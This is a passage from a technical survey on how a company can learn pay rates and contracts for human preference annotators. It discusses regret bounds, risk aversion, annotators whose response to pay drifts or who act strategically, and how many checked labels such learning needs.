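Ai and colleagues showed in September 2026 that the best achievable regret for unrestricted contracts is of order T^(m/(m+1)), up to logarithmic factors, when there are m possible outcomes and every payment lies between 0 and 1.

| Outcomes | Regret, ignoring logarithms | Fall in average loss with 1,000 times the rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | T^(2/3) | 10-fold |
| 3 | T^(3/4) | 5.6-fold |
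| 5 | T^(5/6) | 3.2-fold |

Paying by a five-point grade might motivate annotators better than pass or fail, but in the worst case a good contract takes much longer to find. Refusing the job also counts as an outcome, so if annotators can refuse, a pass-or-fail contract has three outcomes and regret grows as T^(3/4). If the company pays nothing for failed labels, it only has to learn the bonus, and regret falls back to T^(2/3), measured against the best contract that also pays nothing for them.

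The method relies on a change of coordinates. With two outcomes, let x be the bonus for passing and Q(x) the probability that the annotator passes. A higher bonus never lowers Q, but Q may jump. Ai and colleagues describe each contract by the sum

z = x + Q(x)

x and Q(x) rise together, so neither can change by more than z does, and contracts with similar values of z always have similar profits. In the example, a bonus of $0.59 gives z = 0.59 + 0.50 = 1.09, while $0.60 gives z = 0.60 + 0.80 = 1.40. The bonuses are only a cent apart, but the jump in Q puts their z values 0.31 apart.

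The company can't calculate z because it doesn't know Q. It can, however, set up a grid of target values for z and search for a bonus that matches each one. After the nth offer for a target, it changes the bonus to

x − (x + result − z)/(n + 1)

where the result is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If the bonus and the pass rate together exceed the target, the bonus tends to fall, and otherwise it tends to rise. For a target of 1.45, it settles near $0.65, because 0.65 + 0.80 = 1.45. An optimistic rule like UCB1 decides which target to work on in each round.

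The same approach works with more outcomes. With m outcomes, adding the same amount to every payment doesn't change which effort is best, so only the m − 1 differences between payments matter. A grid with spacing ε then has about ε^(−(m−1)) targets. The loss from using a grid is about εT, and the loss from learning is about √(T × ε^(−(m−1))). The two are equal when ε is T^(−1/(m+1)), which gives the T^(m/(m+1)) rate.

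Ai and colleagues also had to construct new hard cases for the lower bound. They found that the proof by Zhu and colleagues fails for more than two outcomes because it treats losses on different outcomes separately, even though they add up.

The algorithm must observe which outcome occurred, not just the total profit. A company already needs to know the outcome to work out what it owes. For annotators, this requires a check in every round, so T counts checked labels or checked batches. The guarantee also assumes that the check measures quality accurately, so if a shortcut passes the check, the algorithm will learn to pay for it.

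### All-or-nothing bonuses and proportional pay

So far we have assumed that the annotator cares only about average pay. Most people also dislike risk, and would rather have a guaranteed $100 than a coin toss for $200. Liu and colleagues study how risk aversion affects contracts for preference annotators.

In their model, the annotator chooses a level of attention η for a batch of labels. The company then checks n of them, for example by repeating questions. Under a bonus contract, it pays a base amount plus a fixed bonus if enough checks succeed. Under a linear contract, it pays a base amount plus an amount proportional to the share of checks that succeed. (Here "linear" refers to the check results, not to a share of the label's value.)

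The benchmark is the profit of a company that can observe attention directly. A real company falls short of it because pay depends partly on luck in the sample, and a risk-averse annotator wants higher average pay to make up for this. Liu and colleagues prove how fast the shortfall shrinks:

- Under the best linear contract, it is of order 1/n.
- Under the best bonus contract, it is of order 1/√(n log n).

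The linear contract does better because its pay varies only as much as the average of n checks does. With a bonus, an annotator who is fairly sure of reaching the threshold gains little from extra attention, so they stop adding it while they could still narrowly miss the threshold and lose the whole bonus. Going from 100 checks to 10,000 reduces the shortfall 100-fold under a linear contract but only about 14-fold under a bonus contract. No other kind of contract can reduce the shortfall faster than the linear contract's 1/n rate.

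More informative checks help both contracts. For an annotator who is careful 80% of the time, a linear contract needs about 18 times as many checks with audits by a divided expert (a = 0.36) as with repeated questions (a = 0.98) to reach the same shortfall. If the annotator doesn't mind risk, a linear contract has no shortfall, however few checks there are.

A serious limitation of these results is that they allow the company to set base pay below zero. In the paper's main numerical example, the ideal linear contract has a base of about −0.62 and pays about 0.83 times the share of repeated answers that match. An annotator whose answers matched less than about 75% of the time would owe the company money.

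Under a linear contract without negative pay, a guesser still earns at least half the maximum, because half of their repeated answers match by chance. Paying more per match also makes the annotator better off, which in this model makes extra pay less motivating. By the same formulas, no such contract could raise attention above about 0.6. A bonus with a high threshold can raise it further, because a guesser has almost no chance of earning the bonus.

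### Learning a bonus contract online

Liu and colleagues also used a simulation, with no human annotators, to test whether a company could find a good bonus contract by trial and error. The company chose among 30 contracts, which combined six bonus sizes from 0.05 to 0.30 with five thresholds from 80% to 97%. It didn't know how much the annotator disliked effort or valued money.

In each of 1,500 rounds, the company offered one contract and the simulated annotator responded in their own interest. The company then used 100 repeated items to estimate the annotator's attention, and scored the contract by the value of that attention minus the payment. A UCB algorithm chose the next contract. Liu and colleagues compared this algorithm with trying each contract once and then keeping the one with the highest score.

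| Method | Value in the last 200 rounds, as a share of the best contract's | Rounds in which it chose the best contract |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | 99.6% | 90.6% |
| One trial each, then commit | 88.6% | 29.0% |

The best contract paid a bonus of 0.15 for at least 85% agreement and produced attention of about 0.82. That bonus is just above the level at which attention jumps. With the same threshold, the annotator's best response is zero attention until the bonus reaches about 0.13, when it jumps to about 0.8. The jump occurs even though the cost of effort rises smoothly, because a little attention has almost no chance of reaching the threshold.

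The 99.6% figure covers only the last 200 rounds, so it excludes what the company lost while it was learning. The comparison also favors UCB, because a sensible pilot study would try each contract more than once. Running 1,500 rounds with 100 repeats each takes 150,000 repeated items, in addition to the ordinary labels.

The simulated annotator was also unusually consistent (δ = 0.02), and the company knew this value. An annotator who repeated only 68% of their choices, like the people retested after three days, would almost never reach 85% on 100 repeats, however careful they were, so they would have no reason to try for the bonus.

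## Annotators whose response to pay changes

The regret bounds assume a fixed response curve, but practice, fatigue and memories of earlier pay can all change how an annotator responds. An algorithm can follow slow changes, though its regret grows faster. Changes caused by the pay-setting itself do more harm, because they can make the wrong rate look best no matter how many labels the company buys. An annotator may also work badly on purpose to get a raise, and the main defences against this stop a company from adjusting one person's pay quickly.

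### Practice, fatigue and harder pairs

*Block Optimism for Nonstationary Bandits with Latent Linear Dynamics* (Hwang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes that would happen anyway from changes that the learner's actions cause. Practice and fatigue mostly happen anyway, but they can still mislead a company that tests different rates at different times.

Suppose an annotator's accuracy rises steadily by ten percentage points over the first 1,000 labels, whatever the pay. The company pays $0.25 a label for the first 500 and $0.50 for the rest. In the running example these two rates cost almost the same, but practice makes $0.50 look 17 cents a label cheaper. Fatigue would instead make the later rate look worse.

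Knowing the direction of the change doesn't help much. Seznec, Ménard and colleagues (2020) prove in *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* that, when the total change is limited, knowing that rewards only ever fall doesn't improve the best achievable worst-case regret rate.

The work can change too. Suppose careful people split 90 to 10 on the pairs in the running example. The response curve then describes someone who is careful 25% of the time when unpaid and almost always when pay is very high. If careful people split 70 to 30 on the next batch, the same increase in attention adds only half as much accuracy, and the best pay falls from $0.37 to $0.14. A company that kept paying $0.37 would lose about six cents a label.

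The company chooses which pairs to send out, so if it can estimate their difficulty, it can learn a separate pay rate for each level of difficulty. *Incentivized Lipschitz Bandits* includes a version in which the learner observes context (here, the difficulty) before each choice. If difficulty and pay are each a single number, the regret bound is of order T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors, compared with T^(2/3) for pay alone.

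### Regret when the curve moves

When the response curve moves, a stricter measure is dynamic regret, which compares each payment with the best rate at that moment. If f_t is the cost curve for label t and m_t is its lowest value, dynamic regret is

Σ [f_t(c_t) − m_t], summed over t = 1, …, T

Nguyen, Gaucher and Vernade (2025), in *Non-Stationary Lipschitz Bandits*, found how fast an algorithm's total loss must grow. They count only significant shifts, which occur when every pay rate has become unsafe since the last such shift. A rate becomes unsafe once its total loss over some stretch of n labels reaches log T × n^(2/3), roughly what an algorithm would lose anyway while learning a fixed curve. Practice that helps equally at every rate never causes a significant shift, because the best rate stays the same.

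If these shifts divide a project of T labels into S phases, the best achievable dynamic regret is of order S^(1/3) × T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, so eight phases roughly double the regret of one. A company would get this regret by learning each phase separately, since S phases of T/S labels each give a total regret of order S × (T/S)^(2/3).

For gradual change, let V be the total variation, which adds up the largest change at any pay rate from each label to the next. A company could start afresh every B labels. Learning would then cost about B^(2/3) per block, or T/B^(1/3) in total, and drift within the blocks would cost about VB. The two are equal when B = (T/V)^(3/4), which gives regret of order

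V^(1/4) × T^(3/4)

Nguyen and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this order in the worst case, and that the regret is never below order T^(2/3).

If an annotator's curve never stops changing, V is proportional to T, so regret is linear. If accuracy at some rates drifts by ten points every 10,000 labels, the formula gives an average loss of about 0.056 errors, or 19 cents, per label, ignoring constants. A company that already pays close to the best rate might do better to keep its current rate.

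Nguyen and colleagues also give an algorithm that achieves these rates without knowing S or V. It works in blocks of 8, 64, 512 labels and so on, dividing the pay range into 2, 4, 8 or more intervals and dropping those that do badly. A dropped interval may later become the best one, so at random times the algorithm runs replays, in which it tries the whole range again on a coarser grid. A block of 32,768 labels has 32 intervals and would include a few dozen replays of 64 labels, each using four intervals. If the algorithm drops every interval, it starts again with the smallest block. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test the algorithm.

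More structure helps here, as it does with a fixed curve. *On Non-Stationary Dynamic Pricing* (2026) gives a lower bound of only √(sT) for a more structured demand model that stays constant within each of s segments. As *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (2026) points out, a company still can't plan its restarts around the total amount of change, because it doesn't know that amount until the project is over. That paper's results, like those of Nguyen and colleagues, apply only if the changes don't depend on what the learner does.

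### Pay judged against earlier pay

That condition fails for workers like those in Yin and colleagues' experiment, who responded to raises and cuts. In a simple model, an annotator compares each offer with a running average of recent pay. Accuracy temporarily rises by two percentage points for every ten cents the offer is above that average, and falls by two for every ten cents below it.

If the company tries many rates in random order, the running average stays near the middle of them. High rates then feel like raises and low rates like cuts, so accuracy appears to rise by 0.2 more per dollar than it does in the long run. In the running example, the company equates the apparent gain with the price:

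0.9 exp(−3c) + 0.2 = 0.3

This gives c = ln(9)/3, or $0.73, twice the best rate. Once the annotator is used to $0.73, the extra accuracy disappears, and the company loses 14 cents on every label.

Further testing won't correct the mistake. If the company now tries $0.37 for a single label, the 37-cent pay cut lowers accuracy by about seven points. The label's expected cost is then 0.383, compared with 0.353 at $0.73, so the company has good reason to keep paying $0.73.

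Ordinary regret doesn't measure this loss either, because it compares each payment with what another rate would have achieved after the same history. By that measure the company did well to pay $0.73. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) explains this problem and proposes policy regret, which compares the company's total cost with what it would have been if the company had paid another rate from the beginning and the annotator had reacted to that rate. After the first few labels, paying $0.73 throughout has a policy regret of 14 cents a label.

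No algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret if people's memories are unlimited. An annotator might take offence at the very first offer and work badly ever after, and nothing the company learned later would undo it. If the reaction fades within m labels, though, the company can hold each rate for a block of τ (tau) labels and treat the block's average as one result. For an algorithm with ordinary regret R(T), Arora and colleagues bound the policy regret by

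τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

Longer blocks reduce the second term, which covers the labels distorted by each change of pay, but increase the first because the company makes fewer decisions. If R(T) is of order T^(2/3), the best block length is of order T^(1/4), and policy regret is of order T^(3/4). The result requires an algorithm whose guarantee holds however the costs arise, which rules out UCB1.

### How long to hold a rate

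If the long-run curve is fixed, the company can do better by running Successive Elimination in phases of doubling length and giving each remaining rate one long block per phase. With ten rates, 20 phases and reactions that last 100 labels, annotators are still reacting to a pay change for at most 20,000 labels. The company can ignore those labels when it compares rates, and regret still grows as T^(2/3).

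But long blocks make it harder to separate the effect of pay from the effect of practice. The table shows the error when the company compares $0.25 with $0.50 by alternating between them. With each label, the annotator's running average moves 1% of the way to current pay, and practice adds ten points of accuracy every 10,000 labels. Both errors favour $0.50 if it comes second.

| Labels per block | Error from earlier pay | Error from practice |
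|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 points | almost none |
| 100 | 4.6 points | 0.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1.0 points | 1.0 points |
| 5,000 | 0.2 points | 5.0 points |

An error of one point is worth about three cents a label. With blocks of 1,000 labels, the company can remove most of the errors from earlier pay and from practice. Ignoring the first 300 labels of each block reduces the error from earlier pay to less than 0.1 points, and ordering the blocks by pay as low, high, high, low cancels the error from practice if annotators improve at a steady rate.

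Companies face the same choice in switchback experiments, which alternate a whole system between two treatments. In simulations from *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024), frequent switching did better when the previous treatment had little lasting effect, and less frequent switching became more efficient as that effect grew. *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* (2026) shows that an estimator that allows for only one period of carry-over is biased if the effect lasts longer than that.

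Hwang and colleagues build a similar warm-up into each block. In their model, actions move a hidden state, such as a person's mood or expectations, and the influence of old actions fades geometrically. Their algorithm updates its estimates using only the results after the warm-up. Its regret is of order √T, compared with T^(2/3) for the earlier method of exploring first and then committing. They measure regret against the best sequence of actions, in which the action may keep changing. The model is too restrictive for most response curves because the reward must be the product of the current action and the hidden state.

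### Working badly to get a raise

An annotator who understands how the company sets pay may plan ahead. For example, the earlier annotator is right 80% of the time when careful and 50% when guessing, and care costs them 18 cents a label in effort. The company pays a bonus for each correct label and doesn't know that $0.60 is enough to make care worthwhile. It offers $0.70 in week 1. In week 2, it raises the bonus to $1 if the week 1 labels look like guesses, and otherwise keeps it at $0.70.

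At $0.70, a careful annotator nets 0.8 × 0.70 − 0.18 = $0.38 per label, while one who guesses earns $0.35. At $1, the careful annotator nets $0.62.

| | Annotator, week 1 | Annotator, week 2 | Company's cost, week 1 | Company's cost, week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful in both weeks | $0.38 | $0.38 | $1.23 | $1.23 |
| Guesses in week 1 | $0.35 | $0.62 | $2.02 | $1.47 |

With 1,000 labels a week, an annotator who guesses in week 1 loses $30 that week and earns an extra $240 in week 2. The company loses $1,030, mostly through bad labels. Even an impatient annotator gains from guessing, as long as they value a dollar in week 2 at more than an eighth of a dollar in week 1.

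The company would see nothing wrong in its records, which contain guesses at $0.70 and careful work at $1, so the raise looks like a success. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, describe the same problem for a seller. A buyer who refuses every price above a few cents leads the algorithm to charge a few cents, and its ordinary regret is low because the buyer would have refused any higher price. They therefore define strategic regret, which compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from an honest buyer.

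Annotators could also hide what they are able to do. In *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts* (2026), an agent chooses which of its possible actions to reveal, and the other party designs a contract without realising that any are missing.

### When regret can stay low

Strategic regret depends on how much the annotator cares about the future. Suppose the annotator values money earned one label later at γ (gamma) times the same amount now, perhaps because they may leave. Their horizon is then H = 1/(1 − γ) labels. Amin and colleagues prove that in the pricing problem, where the buyer is the strategic party, any algorithm has strategic regret of at least order H. Regret is therefore linear if the buyer values the future as much as the present.

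Even slight impatience changes this. For a buyer whose value for the item never changes, *Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders* (2019) reports that the best achievable regret is of order log log T for any fixed γ below 1. An algorithm of Amin and colleagues exploits impatience by starting with a high price and lowering it by a small fraction after each refusal, about 1% when there are 10,000 rounds, so that the buyer gains almost nothing from each lie. A company setting wages could likewise start low and raise its offer slightly after each refusal.

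Another defence is to react slowly. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, show that if the company waits D rounds before using a result, nobody can gain more than γ^D/(1 − γ) by distorting it, with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1. To keep that gain below ε, the company needs a delay of

D = H log(H/ε)

For an annotator with a horizon of 1,000 labels and ε = 0.03, the formula gives a delay of about 10,400 labels. This is conservative because the formula allows for a single bad label changing all later pay. If winning a lasting raise takes 1,000 bad labels, as in the example, a delay of about 1,500 labels is enough. Even that is longer than the annotator's horizon, so the results would mostly set the pay of whoever came next. The delay therefore protects a company that learns one rate for a changing crowd, but it doesn't help much with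 tuning pay for each person.

Delay also slows learning. *Lipschitz Bandits with Arbitrary Feedback Delays* (Liu, Chen and Huang, 2026) gives a regret bound that grows by the square root of the delay summed over all rounds. For a million labels, a delay of 100 labels on each result adds a term about as large as T^(2/3), and a delay of 1,500 adds one about four times as large. When there are only a few prices to compare, Haghtalab and colleagues do better by collecting results in batches, with regret of order √T + H, up to logarithmic factors, if the seller knows γ.

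*Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) extends the delay method to agents with private information and hidden effort. It also obtains regret of order √T, partly because the agent reports some of its private information in every round.

Competition between annotators may be more practical than delay. In the two-week example, an annotator who loses the job earns 20 cents elsewhere, so guessing in week 1 is no longer profitable if it brings more than a 50% chance of losing the work. *Repeated Contracting with Multiple Non-Myopic Agents* (Collina, Gupta and Roth, 2024) studies a company that repeatedly chooses among several forward-looking agents. If the company uses a monotone bandit algorithm, in which better results never make an agent less likely to be chosen, it has no regret in equilibrium for a broad class of contracts. This holds even compared with promising the best agent all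 the work from the start, taking into account how that promise would have changed the agent's behavior.

### Annotators who learn by trial and error

Most annotators probably don't calculate their best plan. They may just keep doing what has worked so far, and then a cut in pay takes time to affect their work. Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024), in *Contracting with a Learning Agent*, study workers who favour whichever action has earned the most in total. In their example, a success is worth 1 to the company, and the worker has three options:

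- No effort costs nothing and never succeeds.
- Moderate effort costs 1/6 and succeeds half the time.
- Full effort costs 1/2 and always succeeds.

With a fixed contract, the company can earn at most 1/3 per round, for example by paying 2/3 for each success. It earns more by paying slightly more than 2/3 per success for the first half of the project and nothing for the second. At the switch, full and moderate effort have equally good records. Full effort then loses 1/2 per round and moderate effort only 1/6, so the worker drops to moderate effort. The worker stays there because moderate effort has a better record than doing nothing until the last round. The company averages 5/12 per round, a quarter more than under the best fixed contract, while the worker ends up with almost nothing.

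An algorithm that tunes pay could do something similar by accident. After a long period at a high rate, annotators would still do good work during a short test of a low one, and the company would underestimate how much accuracy depends on pay. This bias is the opposite of the one from raises and cuts, so a company has to measure how its own annotators react before it can correct for past pay.

Guruganesh and colleagues note that no changing contract beats the best fixed one when workers use a more sophisticated learning rule. Even when workers use the simpler rule, the company gains less from changing the contract if it doesn't know how long the project will last.

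### Payments that change the feedback

Pay can also change what people report without changing the quality of their work. Customers who receive a coupon, for example, tend to say they are more satisfied. *Incentivized Lipschitz Bandits* models a company that pays people to try particular options, and the reward they report is the true reward plus a bias that grows with the payment. Each payment covers the difference in estimated value between the person's favourite option and the recommended one. When the options vary along one dimension, regret and total payments are both of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

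This result doesn't carry over to wages. In that model, someone whose favourite is also the recommended option is paid nothing, so their report is unbiased, but annotators must be paid for every label. Suppose a company measured quality by asking annotators how confident they were, and each extra dollar raised their stated confidence by 20 points without improving their work. The company would again settle on $0.73 instead of $0.37. An expert who doesn't know what the annotator earned can check the labels without this bias.

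### Misreporting preferences to gain influence

Some annotators care more about shaping the model than about money. In *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Hao and Duan (2024) consider labellers who state how likely it is that one answer is better than another. If the company averages their reports, someone who is 70% sure can pull the average further by claiming to be certain. Hao and Duan prove that averaging leads to linear regret against the most accurate labeller. Taking the median does too, because labellers then try to guess where the median will be.

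Their solution is to give each labeller a weight and multiply it after every round by

1 − α × (average squared error)

where α (alpha) sets the speed of adjustment. The error is the difference between the stated probability and the preference that customers later reveal, coded as 1 or 0. A labeller who believes the probability is P and reports x expects a squared error of

(x − P)² + P(1 − P)

which is smallest when x = P. Someone who is 70% sure therefore expects an error of 0.21 when honest and 0.30 when claiming certainty. With five labellers, 100 rounds and the recommended α of about 0.12, the person who exaggerates ends up with about a third of the weight of an equally well-informed honest colleague. Regret is of order √T.

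The proof assumes that labellers want as much total weight as possible, regardless of what the model learns. A labeller who wanted to promote a particular view might accept a lower weight in order to push that view harder. The company also has to find out which answer customers preferred in every pair, and Hao and Duan's simulations used randomly generated preferences. If customers' preferences follow majority taste, the rule will reduce the influence of honest labellers with unusual tastes.

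## How many labels the learning takes

Most annotators supply too few labels for a company to learn each person's response curve. The typical contributor to one large public dataset made 67 comparisons, but telling two similar pay rates apart can take thousands of checked labels. Pooling everyone's labels solves the shortage but hides differences between people. If the current rate is close to the best one, a small pilot or no test costs less than continuous tuning.

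### What annotators earn and how much they label

Pay for this work varies widely. *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (AITraining.jobs, 2026) listed 4,968 openings on December 5, 2026, with a median advertised rate of $50 an hour and a typical range of $35 to $150. The same site's *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026) gave a median of $60 for judging code. Recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys in October, according to *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026).

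Platforms also advertise different pay for the same kind of work. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares openings for US residents. In a typical category, the best-paying platform advertises 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one. In law, medicine and finance, the ratio is 12.5, with a median of $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. Jobs in one category can require different skills, so these gaps don't prove that any platform is paying the wrong rate, but they are large enough that some could be.

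Many workers earn much less than the advertised rates. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* covers 160 US data workers, whose median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for such time. More than half of those given an estimated time per task felt it was often too short for accurate work. Such a limit can flatten the response curve, because a better-paid annotator still can't take longer.

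Dataset papers show how much each person labels. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues paid annotators $28 to $90 an hour, depending on education and country, to build the Community Alignment dataset. They compare it with two older datasets, PRISM and Helpful–Harmless. Wang and colleagues used specialists for HelpSteer3-Preference, such as people with relevant degrees for science questions. In *The urban right to AI* (2026), 18 people compared pairs of images in five two-week batches.

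| Dataset | Comparisons | Annotators | Comparisons per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | 19 (median) |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | about 160,000 | over 6,400 | about 25 (mean) |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | 67 (median) |
| Helpful–Harmless | 169,352 | 115 | about 1,470 (mean) |
| Image pairs | 42,235 | 18 | about 2,350 (mean) |

(The HelpSteer3 figures assume an average of four judgements for each of its 40,476 published pairs.)

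Hourly rates have to be converted into pay per label. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), 300 people each received $3 for a tutorial and ten preference pairs, or at most 30 cents per pair. The running example's best rate is similar, at 37 cents, which comes to about $15 an hour for someone who spends a minute and a half on each pair. At $50 an hour, the same pair would cost $1.25. An hour-long expert comparison, like those in *GDPval*, would cost $400 at the attorneys' rate. If pay and the cost of an error both rise tenfold, the company needs the same number of labels, but all the dollar amounts are ten times as large.

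### Telling two rates apart

Suppose a company wants to know which of two pay rates has the lower cost, and annotators are right about 80% of the time at both. After n checked labels at each rate, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is

√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2/n) = √(0.32/n)

For a gap of Δ to equal two standard errors, the company needs

n = 1.28/Δ²

In the running example, $0.37 and $0.60 differ in cost by about 0.02, so telling them apart takes about 3,200 checked labels at each.

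| Gap in cost | Worth per label | Checked labels at each rate | Labels at each rate if the company checks 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $0.33 | 128 | 2,560 |
| 0.05 | $0.17 | 512 | 10,240 |
| 0.02 | $0.07 | 3,200 | 64,000 |
| 0.007 | $0.02 | 26,000 | 520,000 |

When 5% of labels are checked, resolving a gap of 0.02 takes 128,000 labels in total, which is more than half of Community Alignment and three times as many as the 18 image raters produced. If the reference is right only 80% of the time and its mistakes are independent of the annotator's, all these sample sizes are about 3.8 times as large. Contracts are no easier to learn about, since the simulated search for a bonus contract used 150,000 repeated items, nearly as many as the comparisons in Helpful–Harmless.

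A company needs fewer labels if it checks every label in the test and few or none afterwards. Resolving a gap of 0.02 then takes only 6,400 labels, although the company still pays for 6,400 checks.

### When a guess beats the algorithm

The best possible regret for an arbitrary Lipschitz curve grows as T^(2/3), so the average loss per label shrinks as T^(−1/3). For 10,000 labels, ignoring constants, that is 0.046, or about 15 cents. In the running example, a company that always paid $0.50 would lose 0.007 per label, or about two cents. Even a rate drawn at random between $0 and $1 would lose only 0.035 per label on average.

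The worst-case rate is much higher because it has to cover narrow, hidden dips in cost. The running example's minimum is broad, and every pay rate from about $0.18 to $0.60 has a cost within 0.02 of the lowest. The company would need a huge number of labels to rank these pay rates, but it loses little by picking the wrong one. A worst-case bound can't reflect this, because the company doesn't know beforehand that its minimum is broad.

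UCB1 with five pay levels, at 8.5 cents a label over 10,000 labels, does better than the worst-case rate suggests, but it still loses more than three times as much as the guess.

If the average loss were exactly T^(−1/3), tuning would become worthwhile at about 2.8 million labels for a company paying $0.50, but at only about 860 for a company paying $1. A few companies may reach 2.8 million, since Liu and colleagues say that model developers combine millions of human preference labels from public and private sources. On a project the size of Community Alignment, though, even perfect knowledge of the curve would save the company paying $0.50 only about $5,500, compared with about $82,000 for the company paying $1.

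The cost of an error matters too. If an error costs $100 instead of $3.33, the best pay in the running example is $1, and the guess of $0.50 costs $4.70 more per label than the best pay. Comparing the two rates then takes about 600 checked labels at each. At $2 a check, the comparison costs $2,400, which the company recovers after about 500 labels at the better rate. Such a company should test large changes in pay first, because they need the fewest checks and may save the most.

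### One curve per person or one for everyone

Suppose 100 annotators supply 2,000 labels each. If the company learns a separate curve for each person, the average loss per label at the T^(2/3) rate is 2,000^(−1/3), or 0.079. If everyone has the same curve and the company pools their labels, the average loss is 200,000^(−1/3), or 0.017. Under more realistic conditions, where the company checks 5% of labels against a reference that is right 80% of the time, these losses rise to 0.30 and 0.065.

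Two thousand labels is a lot for one person. The median in Community Alignment is 67 labels per person, and with that many, the guarantee only limits the average loss to 0.25. In the running example, the company would lose at most 0.105 per label even if it always paid the worst amount between $0 and $1, so the guarantee is worthless.

Pooling has a drawback when annotators respond differently to pay. Suppose half of them respond as in the running example, while the other half are equally accurate at any rate. The best pay is $0.37 for the first group and nothing for the second, assuming they would still work. The best single rate is about $0.14, which loses 0.036 a label on average, or 12 cents, compared with paying everyone their own best rate.

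This difference between people is large, but learning a separate curve for each person costs an extra 0.062 a label, so pooling is still better. Separate curves would become the better choice only after about 11,000 labels per person. At the image raters' pace, that would take most of a year, and practice might have changed the curves by then.

### Groups, features and shared priors

A company can also share some information between annotators without treating them all alike. The table compares several methods on the same 200,000 labels. Its figures ignore constants, so small differences between rows mean little.

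| Method | Regret rate | Average loss per label |
|---|---|---|
| One curve for everyone | T^(2/3) | 0.017 |
| Two groups of 50 | T^(2/3) in each group | 0.022 |
| Ten groups of ten | T^(2/3) in each group | 0.037 |
| One annotator feature | T^(3/4) | 0.047 |
| Two annotator features | T^(4/5) | 0.087 |
| A separate curve for each person | T^(2/3) for each person | 0.079 |

If the company could split annotators into two groups, those who respond to pay and those who don't, it would save 0.036 a label for an extra learning loss of only 0.004. With one in five annotators in the wrong group, it would still get nearly half of the saving. If the groups have nothing to do with how people respond to pay, the company has the extra learning loss and saves nothing.

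The right groups are hard to find. Companies already sort annotators by country, language and qualifications, but these may predict how accurate people are rather than how much their accuracy changes with pay. Comparing each person's slow and quick labels, as suggested earlier, may be a better way to group them.

The company can also treat a measured feature, such as years of experience, as context instead of forming groups. It assumes that people with similar experience respond similarly to pay. *Stream-based Online Active Learning in a Contextual Multi-Armed Bandit Framework* (Song, 2016) divides both the feature and the arms into small ranges. For annotators in each range of experience, the algorithm would try every range of pay in turn, drop the ones that did badly, and stop buying checks once the rest looked about equally good. With one feature and one pay rate, regret is of order T^(3/4).

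Each extra feature slows the learning. With two features, the average loss is already higher than when learning each person's curve separately. If a feature turns out to be irrelevant, the company's learning loss is 0.047 instead of 0.017, and it still loses the 0.036 from ignoring the real differences between people.

Costly checks normally make regret grow faster, but Song gets the same regret rate as if checks were free, because a check in this model costs less as the learner's estimate becomes more precise. Experts who charge $2 to recheck a label probably won't lower their price just because the company has become more confident.

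A shared prior lets the company start with the crowd's average response and adjust it as each person's labels come in. Suppose it wants to know how much each annotator improves when pay rises from $0.25 to $0.50. In the mixed crowd, half improve by 7.5 percentage points and half don't improve, so the average is 3.7 points and the standard deviation is also 3.7. If each person supplies 1,000 labels at each rate and the company checks 5% of them, the standard error of one person's measured improvement is 8 points. The best weight for that person's own result is then

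3.7²/(3.7² + 8²) = 0.18

and the crowd's average gets the other 0.82. An annotator who seemed to improve by 20 points would get an estimate of about 7. If the company checked every label, the weight on the person's own result would rise to 0.81.

When checks are scarce, a wrong prior causes lasting losses. Suppose the company took its average from an earlier project with easier pairs, on which the raise improved accuracy by 10 points. Its estimates would average roughly 9 points, about five too high. The raise costs the equivalent of 7.5 points, so the company would give it to most annotators. It would lose about 12 cents a label on them, because half of them don't respond to the raise.

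Small errors in pay matter much less than large ones. *Structured Dynamic Pricing* (2023) studies a seller who shares information across many customer segments. It bounds the lost revenue in each segment using the squared distance between the price charged and the best price, so halving the error cuts the bound to a quarter. The same is true of pay near a smooth minimum, so a rough estimate from the crowd may be good enough.

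### Assuming a logistic curve

The company has much less to learn if it knows the curve's formula. A logistic response curve has two unknown numbers:

p(c) = 1/(1 + exp(−a − bc))

Here a determines accuracy at zero pay, and b determines how strongly accuracy responds to pay. The curve never rises by more than b/4 per dollar, so it is Lipschitz.

In pricing problems with a known formula, worst-case regret is typically of order √T. For an annotator with 2,000 labels, that gives an average loss of 0.022 per label, so knowing the formula helps about as much as pooling 100 people's labels without it. Doing both reduces the average loss to 0.002.

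*Dynamic Pricing in High-dimensions* (2016) explains why regret can't always grow more slowly than √T. Some prices are uninformative: different demand curves predict the same sales at them. Pay rates can be uninformative too. Suppose an annotator is right 80% of the time at $0.37. Curves with b = 1 and b = 4 both fit this, but the best pay is zero on the first and about $0.63 on the second. More labels at $0.37 will never show which curve is correct. The company has to try other rates to find out, and it loses money if $0.37 was already the best rate.

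If the company already knows b, which measures how strongly annotators respond to pay, regret grows only as log T. *On Dynamic Pricing with Covariates* (2021) shows this for a linear demand curve. The loss in each round is proportional to the squared error in the estimate of a, which is of order 1/t after t rounds, so the total loss over T rounds grows as about log T. The company could therefore estimate b from the whole crowd and learn only a for each person. But this fails if annotators differ in how strongly they respond to pay, which is the main reason for setting individual rates.

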